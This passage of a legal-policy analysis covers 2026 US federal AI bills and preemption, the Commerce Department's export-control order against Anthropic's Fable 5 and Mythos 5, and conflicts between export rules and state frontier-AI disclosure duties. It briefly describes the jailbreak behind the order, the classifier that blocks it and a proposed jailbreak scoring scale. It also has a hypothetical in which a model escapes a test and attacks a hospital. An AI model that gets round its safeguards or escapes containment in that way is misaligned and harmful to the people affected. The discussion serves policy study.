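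The draft offered federal rules in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws on model development. CAISI would leave NIST, get $100 million a year and oversee transparency and audits. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which no California official can do under SB 53. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework proposed up to then, but he found gaps. CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but it was unclear what would happen if the developer hired one and ignored the findings. The whistleblower clause protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported a serious but legal danger.

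The draft would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but not generally applicable laws or rules on "post-deployment activities". Development would include setting the goals of training, training or substantially modifying a model, and deciding before deployment whether it meets safety thresholds. A safety framework describes that kind of decision, so the draft would almost certainly preempt the main duties in the state frontier AI laws. A state might try to save its incident-reporting rules by arguing that they concern what happens after release, but that argument would not cover incidents during development, such as a theft of unreleased weights.

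The clause's reach beyond these laws would depend on how courts read the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing federal preemption statute uses. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and a company can comply only by retraining its model. A court that looked only at the state law's wording would leave it in force, because the law regulates the service and doesn't mention training, but a court that looked at its practical effect might find it preempted as a command about how to train the model.

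Bullock expects courts to look at practical effect. He relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court decision about a federal law that stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Court held that California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". California won its later pork case, *National Pork Producers*, where no federal preemption clause applied. *Harris* is a helpful but not conclusive comparison because, as Bullock concedes, the slaughterhouse statute was worded more broadly than the AI draft.

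On his reading, the draft would almost certainly preempt AB 2013, Colorado's new AI act, and parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also preempt chatbot safety laws such as Idaho's. These laws have little to do with weapons or China, so national security is a poor reason to suspend them, even if it may be a good reason for uniform rules on frontier models. The sponsors could meet this objection by limiting preemption to state laws on catastrophic risk, a compromise Bullock would accept.

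Bullock worries even more about laws that states have yet to pass. The three-year ban would probably cover 2027 to 2029, when he expects more capable models to make stronger laws politically possible. California's proposed safety standards and testing are an early example of what the ban could block, since any that applied before a model's release would regulate development as the draft defines it. The time limit partly answers his fear of being left with the rules of 2026, because states would regain their authority unless Congress renewed the ban. But three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could renew the ban without improving the federal rules.

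### From a ceiling to a floor

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The sponsors said it would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports and so avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were reportedly working on another bill, but Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that a deal appeared far off.

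Meanwhile, opponents of preemption cited national security in support of their position. ARI's coalition told senators that the federal government should set binding standards for advanced AI because security was at stake. It wanted those standards to be a minimum that states could exceed.

The three leading bills of early December would set federal minimum standards without preempting stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

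| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff placed inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before release | Binding federal safety standards, with power to block release |
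| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also allow CAISI to limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and to require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Supporters of exclusive federal control might want Washington to have these kinds of powers, but the bill's sponsors evidently see no need to preempt state law in order to create them.

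A federal floor would not guarantee that every state duty continued, because the state laws have their own provisions for giving way to a federal system. The whole Illinois act would give way, but only to a federal system that requires independent audits. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts use independent organizations and might meet this condition. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three bills, relies on government evaluators and might not, so it could leave the Illinois act fully in effect.

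None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still only a discussion draft. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again in a Congress that Democrats control. Trump could veto any of them. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, although Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about her bill. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if it became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, six months after Illinois's audits become compulsory.

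## How far do federal export controls reach AI models?

While Congress debates new powers over frontier models, the Commerce Department has already used existing export controls, which took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June 2026. Opponents of SB 1047 had cited export controls as a reason to leave frontier models to the federal government, so the scope of those controls matters. They can cover the weights of a closed model, but lawyers disagree about whether they can also cover a conversation with a chatbot.

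### From the statute to a licence

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its text, in govinfo's *Authority of the President*, directs the President to control exports and to prevent unauthorized transfers of American technology to foreign persons, whether abroad or in the United States. The Commerce Secretary may list controlled items, require licences and notify individual companies that they need one. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does most of this through the Export Administration Regulations.

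Almost everything in the United States or of American origin is "subject to" these regulations, as BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains. But an exporter needs a licence only if another rule requires one, either because the item is on the Commerce Control List or because of who will use it and for what.

The regulations define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using or repairing an item, according to DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from a Pentagon agency. The design for a chip can therefore be technology, though the chip itself is not. The definition lists "models" among the forms that technology can take, alongside blueprints and diagrams. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, traces that word to 1996 or earlier, long before today's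 AI models existed.

Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. If an engineer in Boston gives controlled chip designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, BIS treats the designs as exported to India. American citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

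A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives technology or source code in speech or writing. Merely seeing a machine is not necessarily a release. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release either.

The regulations do not cover published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it and freely pass it on, for instance from a website. A developer therefore appears to escape the controls if it posts its weights for anyone to download, but not if it keeps them secret. BIS has made exceptions to this rule for some encryption software and for certain files used to manufacture gun parts, so it could presumably make one for weights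 too.

Most licence requirements come from published rules, but an is-informed letter lets BIS impose one on a single company immediately and in private. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Companies have limited means of challenging these letters because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual public-comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review of agency action (govinfo, *Administrative procedure*).

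### The abandoned control on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the Commerce Control List under entry 4E091. The rule also capped chip exports to many countries. The entry covered the weights themselves, so it would not have affected a foreign customer who only sent questions to a model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The Harvard essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Officials could more easily revive an entry that had not been formally removed, but either way developers no longer had to seek licences under the rule.

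Rozenshtein, a law professor who argued for federal preemption in 2024, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export-control law on AI had consisted almost entirely of chip controls until June 2026.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

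On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

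Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by lawyers who sued the government on behalf of one of Anthropic's customers. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had given no specific details of the danger.

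### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides' accounts begin with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic says researchers at Amazon found it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Rozenshtein recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments.

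Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company first described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It then gave the same task to eight other models, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

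The Kimi result weakens the government's case, because Chinese intelligence officers would gain nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers extracted. Officials may have feared that the same method would unlock more of the underlying model's hacking abilities. Anthropic denies that the method exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, and the evaluation Kessler mentioned does not appear to be public.

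Some people suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

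### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown adds that he exempted foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained blocked. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes some sense because it had few users and the government knew who they were.

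Meanwhile Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly even of the old safeguards, which had led to the order.

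Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on releases of its current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

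### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Rozenshtein distinguished three things an order like this might control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any use of the model. The law is clearest about the weights.

| Transaction | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer copies secret weights to a server abroad | The weights | Usually, though the regulations exempt some securely encrypted copies |
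| A foreign engineer in California works directly with the weights | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A foreign student in New York uses the model online | Answers | Disputed |
| A customer in Canada uses the model online | Answers | Disputed |
| Someone abroad downloads published weights | The weights | No, because published information is outside the regulations |

Even the foreign engineer's case is uncertain, because the deemed-export rule would not apply if a court classed weights as object code rather than technology. Weights resemble object code in that a computer runs them and a person can learn little by reading them. They are probably technology, according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay. A control limited to weights would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it might have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from helping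 to fix the flaw.

The argument about outputs is more promising for the government. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user information necessary to develop a hacking tool that the regulations control, that answer might itself be technology, and sending it would release it. But Lutnick's order named the models, not a type of answer, and he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. This theory might justify blocking certain requests. To justify banning every conversation, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, a point the two sides disputed.

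Commerce's position is weakest if it depends on access alone. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website. A Fable 5 customer likewise sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code.

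The government could reply that access to Fable 5 gradually gives away the technology if a Chinese company can copy some of the model's abilities from millions of answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay rejects this argument by comparison with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison helps but doesn't settle the question, because BIS expressly excluded object code and has written nothing similar about AI models. Still, the risk of distillation would better justify an order against mass copying by Chinese companies than one that cut off a lawyer in Toronto.

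Commerce might also cite a rule that BIS added in December 2024, under which a key that unlocks software needs the same authorization as the software. A login to Fable 5 is similar to such a key. But the rule seems written for customers who have a copy of the software and need a code to run it, and Anthropic's customers have no copy.

### Lutnick's two legal grounds

Even if using a model is an export, it needs a licence only if a rule requires one. Lutnick cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. He could argue that a Russian agency might get access through someone in London, but Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this basis.

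He also relied on a section of the 2018 act about emerging technologies essential to national security. That section allows interim controls, including notice to a single company. But in the text FindLaw reproduces, these controls apply to technology that officials have identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the process. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked what standard he had applied and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. In July, Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State,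 Defense and Energy departments normally review, so he did not really answer the question about emerging technologies.

Like sanctions law, the 2018 act also limits controls on "informational materials" such as publications. The limit appears in both the act's general provisions and its section on emerging technologies, although the Harvard essay suggests that export-control law lacks it. A challenger could therefore argue that a model, or at least its answers, is information that Commerce may not control, but no court has decided whether the protection extends that far.

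### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

One of Anthropic's customers made that argument in court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The court never ruled on whether using a model is an export.

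Congress could answer that question itself. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let Commerce control a foreign person's use of an American item over the internet if the Secretary found that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they could not legally buy.

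During the House debate, reproduced in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Critics of the Fable order can cite this as useful evidence that Commerce lacked the authority it claimed five months later, but it is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency may already have. Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, said more cautiously that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

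One of the bill's cosponsors described it as a measure about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text refers to any foreign person. It would probably let Commerce repeat the Fable order with much stronger legal authority. The bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Like the pending AI bills, it will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends.

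### Controls in December 2026

There is no public sign that Commerce now enforces a licence requirement aimed specifically at frontier models or their weights. Lutnick has withdrawn the June controls, and the administration abandoned the 2025 control on weights. Because "is informed" letters are confidential, another developer could have received one without the public knowing.

General rules still apply to secret weights, so a developer could not, for example, knowingly send them to Russian military intelligence without a licence. The controls on advanced chips and rented computing power affect what Chinese companies can train but not whether they can use an American chatbot.

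Officials can also influence releases without ordering anything. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the nominally voluntary testing process in Executive Order 14409.

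The federal government has real power over frontier models, but a developer cannot tell what would lead officials to use it again. Lutnick did not explain how serious a jailbreak must be to justify an order, and Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's final letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Rozenshtein called the original order "standardless". Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a statute to set the process.

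Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities unavailable elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, according to Anthropic's own evidence. The scale would only guide companies unless the government adopted it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models it covered. Kessler expects more federal rules on releases, but he told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

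Even with a clearer standard, export-control law would not cover much of the subject, because it governs what foreigners may receive. It does not require a developer to assess the risk of a biological weapon or to report a death in California. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have complied with Lutnick's order and kept offering Fable 5 to Americans throughout June without repairing the flaw.

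## Can a developer obey both export controls and state disclosure rules?

Export controls limit what a developer may give to foreign persons, and the state frontier AI laws require it to disclose information about its models. As the laws stand in December 2026, a developer can nearly always obey both. The states require descriptions, summaries and test results, but none of the three acts expressly requires a developer to hand over model weights or source code. A conflict could still arise if a report described a dangerous ability in enough detail to show a foreign person how to use it.

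The confidential reports that states designed to protect secrets can carry more export risk than public ones. With a few exceptions, export controls do not cover published, unclassified information, so a developer that posts a technical passage on its website for everyone to read has probably not violated them. If it shows the same passage, unpublished, to a Canadian analyst at a state agency, it may have made a deemed export.

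### What each duty requires

| Duty | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Where controlled technology could come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk | The public | Detailed test methods |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about a new model and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments | The public | Results that include a working method of attack |
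| Internal-use summary | Assessed catastrophic risks from models it uses itself | A state agency | Abilities of unreleased models |
| Incident report | The date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short statement | A state agency | A technical account of what the model did |
| Whistleblower report | Whatever the employee chooses to include | The Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues | Attachments such as code |
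| Illinois audit | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | A private auditor | Unredacted documents and test records |

The public documents are the easiest to write without disclosing controlled technology. A safety framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous. It might set the threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Nobody could build a hacking tool from a statement this general, and it is unlikely to count as technology under the export rules. Unlike California's act, New York's, in the version published by the New York State Senate, requires the developer to describe its practices "in detail", but it does not require the developer to disclose the tests themselves.

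The transparency report includes a model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can report that a model completed 12 of 20 simulated break-ins and still withhold the code the model used. Illinois also asks for these summaries in a machine-readable format, which doesn't change how much the developer reveals.

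Internal-use summaries are more sensitive because they may cover models the public has never heard of. By default, large developers send them every three months to California's Office of Emergency Services and to the agencies in New York and Illinois. Developers have to summarize only the assessments they have made, and the summaries do not have to explain how to carry out the attacks assessed.

Whistleblower reports are harder to control because the employee chooses the contents. California's SB 53 bars developers from preventing employees who work on serious risks from reporting dangers or violations to the Attorney General, among others. Illinois has a similar rule, while New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. SB 53 only requires the developer to allow the report, and it does not excuse the employee from export law. A company could probably forbid staff to give controlled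 code to foreign persons, but it probably could not use that rule to stop them from reporting the danger in ordinary words.

SB 53's anonymous internal reporting channel creates a less obvious problem. A large developer must share the reports it receives, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The only exception is for an officer or director whom the report accuses. If an engineer attaches controlled technology to a report and one director is a foreign person, sharing the full report with that director could be an export. The act does not specify whether the company may remove the attachment first.

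The Illinois audit has the widest reach. The Illinois General Assembly's act requires a developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. This wording is open-ended, but checking whether the developer complied with the act should rarely require a copy of the weights. For instance, an auditor can check that a company protects its weights by examining access logs and interviewing security staff.

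The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require raise no export problem, since they list owners, addresses and contacts.

### What a developer may redact

Section 22757.12(f) of SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. New York and Illinois copied this clause almost word for word. A developer that finds controlled technology in a draft transparency report can therefore remove it without breaking any of the three acts.

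The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why. For example, it might write that it cut two paragraphs about a flaw in another company's software because they would help attackers. If that description would reveal too much, the developer may say less, because the duty to explain applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

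No state official has to approve a redaction, and SB 53 doesn't expressly give any official the right to see what was removed. The Attorney General could sue over an incomplete document and try to obtain the original in the lawsuit, and the five-year retention rule would help with that. But officials would first have to suspect a problem. A developer that cut an embarrassing test result and cited national security might never have to defend the decision.

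SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have given the state more access by letting the Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol and audit report on request. A developer could have redacted the public versions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law made confidential. The bill did not list national security as a separate ground for redaction, though the listed grounds would have covered most national security information.

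The bill would also have produced more sensitive documents. Developers would have had to describe in detail in their protocols how tests dealt with later modifications of a model, and to keep enough information about each test for outsiders to repeat it. The bill did not expressly require them to send those test records to the state.

Giving the Attorney General access would not in itself have broken export law, because a state lawyer who is an American citizen is not a foreign person. The bill kept protocols and audit reports out of public records but did not restrict which officials could read them. If the Attorney General had assigned a foreign national to read a protocol containing controlled technology, the developer might have needed a licence before granting access. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by giving the state less to read, but that also makes unjustified redactions harder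 to catch.

### Reports that go only to the state

The redaction clause applies when a developer "publishes" documents, but a developer sends its internal-use summaries and incident reports to an agency rather than publishing them. On the plain wording, it has no express right to redact them, even though they may be more sensitive than anything on its website.

The reports do have other protection. California exempts them from its public records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit internal-use reports to staff with "a specific need to know". But these rules apply after the agency has the information, and an export violation could occur as soon as a foreign analyst opens a report.

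California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services can also pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and must "strongly consider" national security when they do. Illinois has the same rule. New York's office may forward both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it may take security risks into account but doesn't have to. None of the acts mentions the nationality of the people who will read the reports or summaries.

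This gap matters little as long as an incident report needs only a "short and plain statement", because the developer can leave out the dangerous details without needing a right to redact them. It would matter much more if states demanded fuller accounts. New York's office can already add reporting requirements by regulation, and the act's redaction clause would not clearly cover documents sent under a new rule.

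California may go the same way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, says the state has to choose how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to handle incident information. It also recommends that California ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Governor's November 2026 proposals would expand incident reporting too. They also include independent testing, and a tester working with an unreleased model might need far more than a summary, possibly including direct access to its weights.

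### Foreign staff, secret letters and classified results

A state agency may employ foreign nationals, and an audit firm competing for scarce AI specialists probably will. Illinois lets developers impose security protocols on auditors, such as requiring them to read documents on the company's premises and take no notes. Those measures prevent leaks but not deemed exports, because a foreign auditor who reads controlled technology in the developer's office has still received it.

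The developer can ask the audit firm to assign someone else, which the act's open-ended list of security protocols allows. The developer could also seek a licence. Under the original June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a foreign auditor could not have used either model without a licence.

The Commerce Department does not publish its is-informed letters, as Just Security notes, but recipients aren't necessarily barred from disclosing them, since Anthropic announced its June order the same day. Even if a letter did forbid disclosure, the developer could write in its transparency report that only Americans may use the model, without mentioning the letter. SB 53 requires the report to state any general restrictions on who may use the model or how. Customers would discover the restriction anyway when they tried to log in.

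The developer would have to avoid giving a false reason for the restriction. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Declining to give a reason would be much safer than blaming a technical fault.

Classified test results could put a developer in a more awkward position. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA shares its classified assessments of models' cyber abilities with developers "as appropriate". Most of the order's system is voluntary, but developers cannot opt out of these assessments and may never learn the results (Breaking Defense, 2026), in which case they could not disclose them.

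Even if the NSA tells the developer the result of its test, SB 53 probably doesn't require the developer to publish it. The transparency report must summarize assessments conducted under the developer's own safety framework, and an NSA test normally wouldn't be one of them. If the developer wrote NSA testing into its framework, it would have to summarize the results, but it could redact them to protect national security and comply with the law on classified information.

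A developer faces a harder problem when its own tests find little danger but a classified test finds a great deal. Publishing only the reassuring result could mislead the public, and publishing the classified one would reveal a secret. The developer could delay the release, or say that it has withheld material information about the model's cyber abilities. If officials objected even to that statement, it could publish its own results without claiming that they show the model is safe. It would face the same problem with an internal-use summary, but could not rely on the redaction clause.

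### From a cyber flaw to an audit

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the federal government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Their statement does not identify the affected algorithms.

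SB 53 would not have required the companies to report the discovery as a critical safety incident. The definition requires actual harm or a model deceiving its developer, and finding a flaw involves neither. They might have had to mention the discovery in an internal-use summary if they had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. But the act's definition of that term covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a person break encryption doesn't fit that part of the definition.

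A more serious discovery would test both sets of rules. Suppose that in March 2028, when every duty in the three state acts applies, a large developer's unreleased model finds an unknown flaw in software that runs hospital networks and writes code to exploit it. To make the case as hard as possible, assume that export rules control the code. The developer tells federal officials, and Commerce responds with an is-informed letter about the model. In April the model escapes from a test, attacks a hospital and causes a patient's death.

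| Date in 2028 | Event | Export controls | State duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The model finds the flaw | Foreign staff need a licence to see the code | No incident report yet |
| 6 March | The is-informed letter arrives | Foreign persons need a licence to receive the model | No new duty |
| 31 March | The quarter ends | Foreign officials need a licence to see the code | Internal-use summaries to all three states |
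| 10 April, 9 a.m. | The developer learns of the attack and the death, and other patients are in danger | No change | Tell an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 11 April, New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 13 April, and California by 25 April |
| 20 April | The developer materially changes its safety framework | No change | Publish the new version and the reasons by 20 May |
| 1 June | It releases the model to Americans | Foreign customers need a licence | Publish the transparency report by release |
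| 1 October | It receives the Illinois audit report | Foreign auditors needed a licence to see the code | Publish a summary and the redacted report by 31 October |

The March summary could say that the model exploited an unknown flaw in widely used network software, and that the company restricted access to it. The incident report could say that the model escaped a test and disrupted a hospital, and that a patient died. The report would also have to give the date, explain why the incident qualified and say whether it arose from internal use, but neither document would need to include the code.

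The hospital's engineers, however, might need to see the code to stop the attack. If one of them were a foreign national, the developer might have to choose quickly between waiting for a licence and risking a violation. That would be a serious problem with the export rules, but no state disclosure duty would have caused it. The 24-hour rule requires the developer to warn an authority such as the police, not to give the hospital technical details.

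If the software's maker has repaired the flaw by June, the developer could describe it openly in the transparency report. Otherwise, the developer could redact the description, give a general reason for the redaction and keep the full text until June 2033.

### When is it impossible to obey both?

Under impossibility preemption, federal law displaces a state duty if a private party cannot comply with both. The test is hard to meet. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), California barred avocados with too little oil, even if they met federal maturity standards. The Supreme Court found no impossibility, because Florida growers could satisfy both governments by leaving the fruit on the trees longer. A developer is in a similar position if it can satisfy a state by sending a summary that omits the controlled details.

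*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), a case about drug labels, is more helpful to developers. Patients argued that state law required stronger warnings on a generic drug, but federal law required the drug's label to match the brand-name version's. The manufacturers could have asked the Food and Drug Administration to change both labels. The Court held that this option did not save the patients' claims, because the manufacturers could not meet the state duty without the agency's help. By the same reasoning, a state could not defend a duty to hand over controlled technology by telling the developer to apply for an export licence that Commerce might refuse.

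The state also might not be able to argue that the developer could obey both laws by withdrawing the model. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a drug company could avoid conflicting duties by no longer selling the drug. If withdrawing a product counted as obeying both rules, hardly any two rules about a product would conflict.

Few of the current state duties meet this test. A developer can choose auditors who may lawfully see the material, describe a restriction without mentioning a secret letter, and leave attack code out of its reports. A real conflict is most likely in the case of the foreign director. If SB 53 requires the company to share an employee's entire report with that director, including a controlled attachment, the company may need a licence to comply. A court might avoid the conflict by deciding that a version without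 the attachment is enough.

Even if the court found a conflict, the developer would win only a narrow exemption. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted", so the developer could withhold the attachment from that director but would still have to run the anonymous channel and share everything else. Under a separate clause, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which might include a testing agreement. New York and Illinois have no such clause, so a developer there would have to rely on the Constitution.

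New York might create another conflict if its office accepted a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. A developer that chose the federal standard would have to send copies of its federal reports to the state at the same time. Those reports could contain classified details that a state official is not allowed to see. The developer could avoid the problem by following New York's ordinary reporting rules instead, so a court might well find that it could obey both federal and state law.

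### Drafting the conflict away

A short amendment to each act would resolve most of these cases. It could allow a developer to omit information from anything it publishes, shares or sends under the act if federal law forbids giving that information to the recipient. The developer would have to say that it had withheld something, unless federal law forbade that too. This would cover the cases involving foreign directors, confidential reports and classified results. The amendment could also say that such an omission is not by itself a misleading statement, while leaving false explanations punishable.

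The amendment would also give developers another excuse for secrecy. States could limit this abuse by letting a named official inspect the withheld text where federal law allows, much as SB 1047 would have done. The official would have to be legally allowed to receive controlled technology, and might need a federal security clearance to see anything classified.

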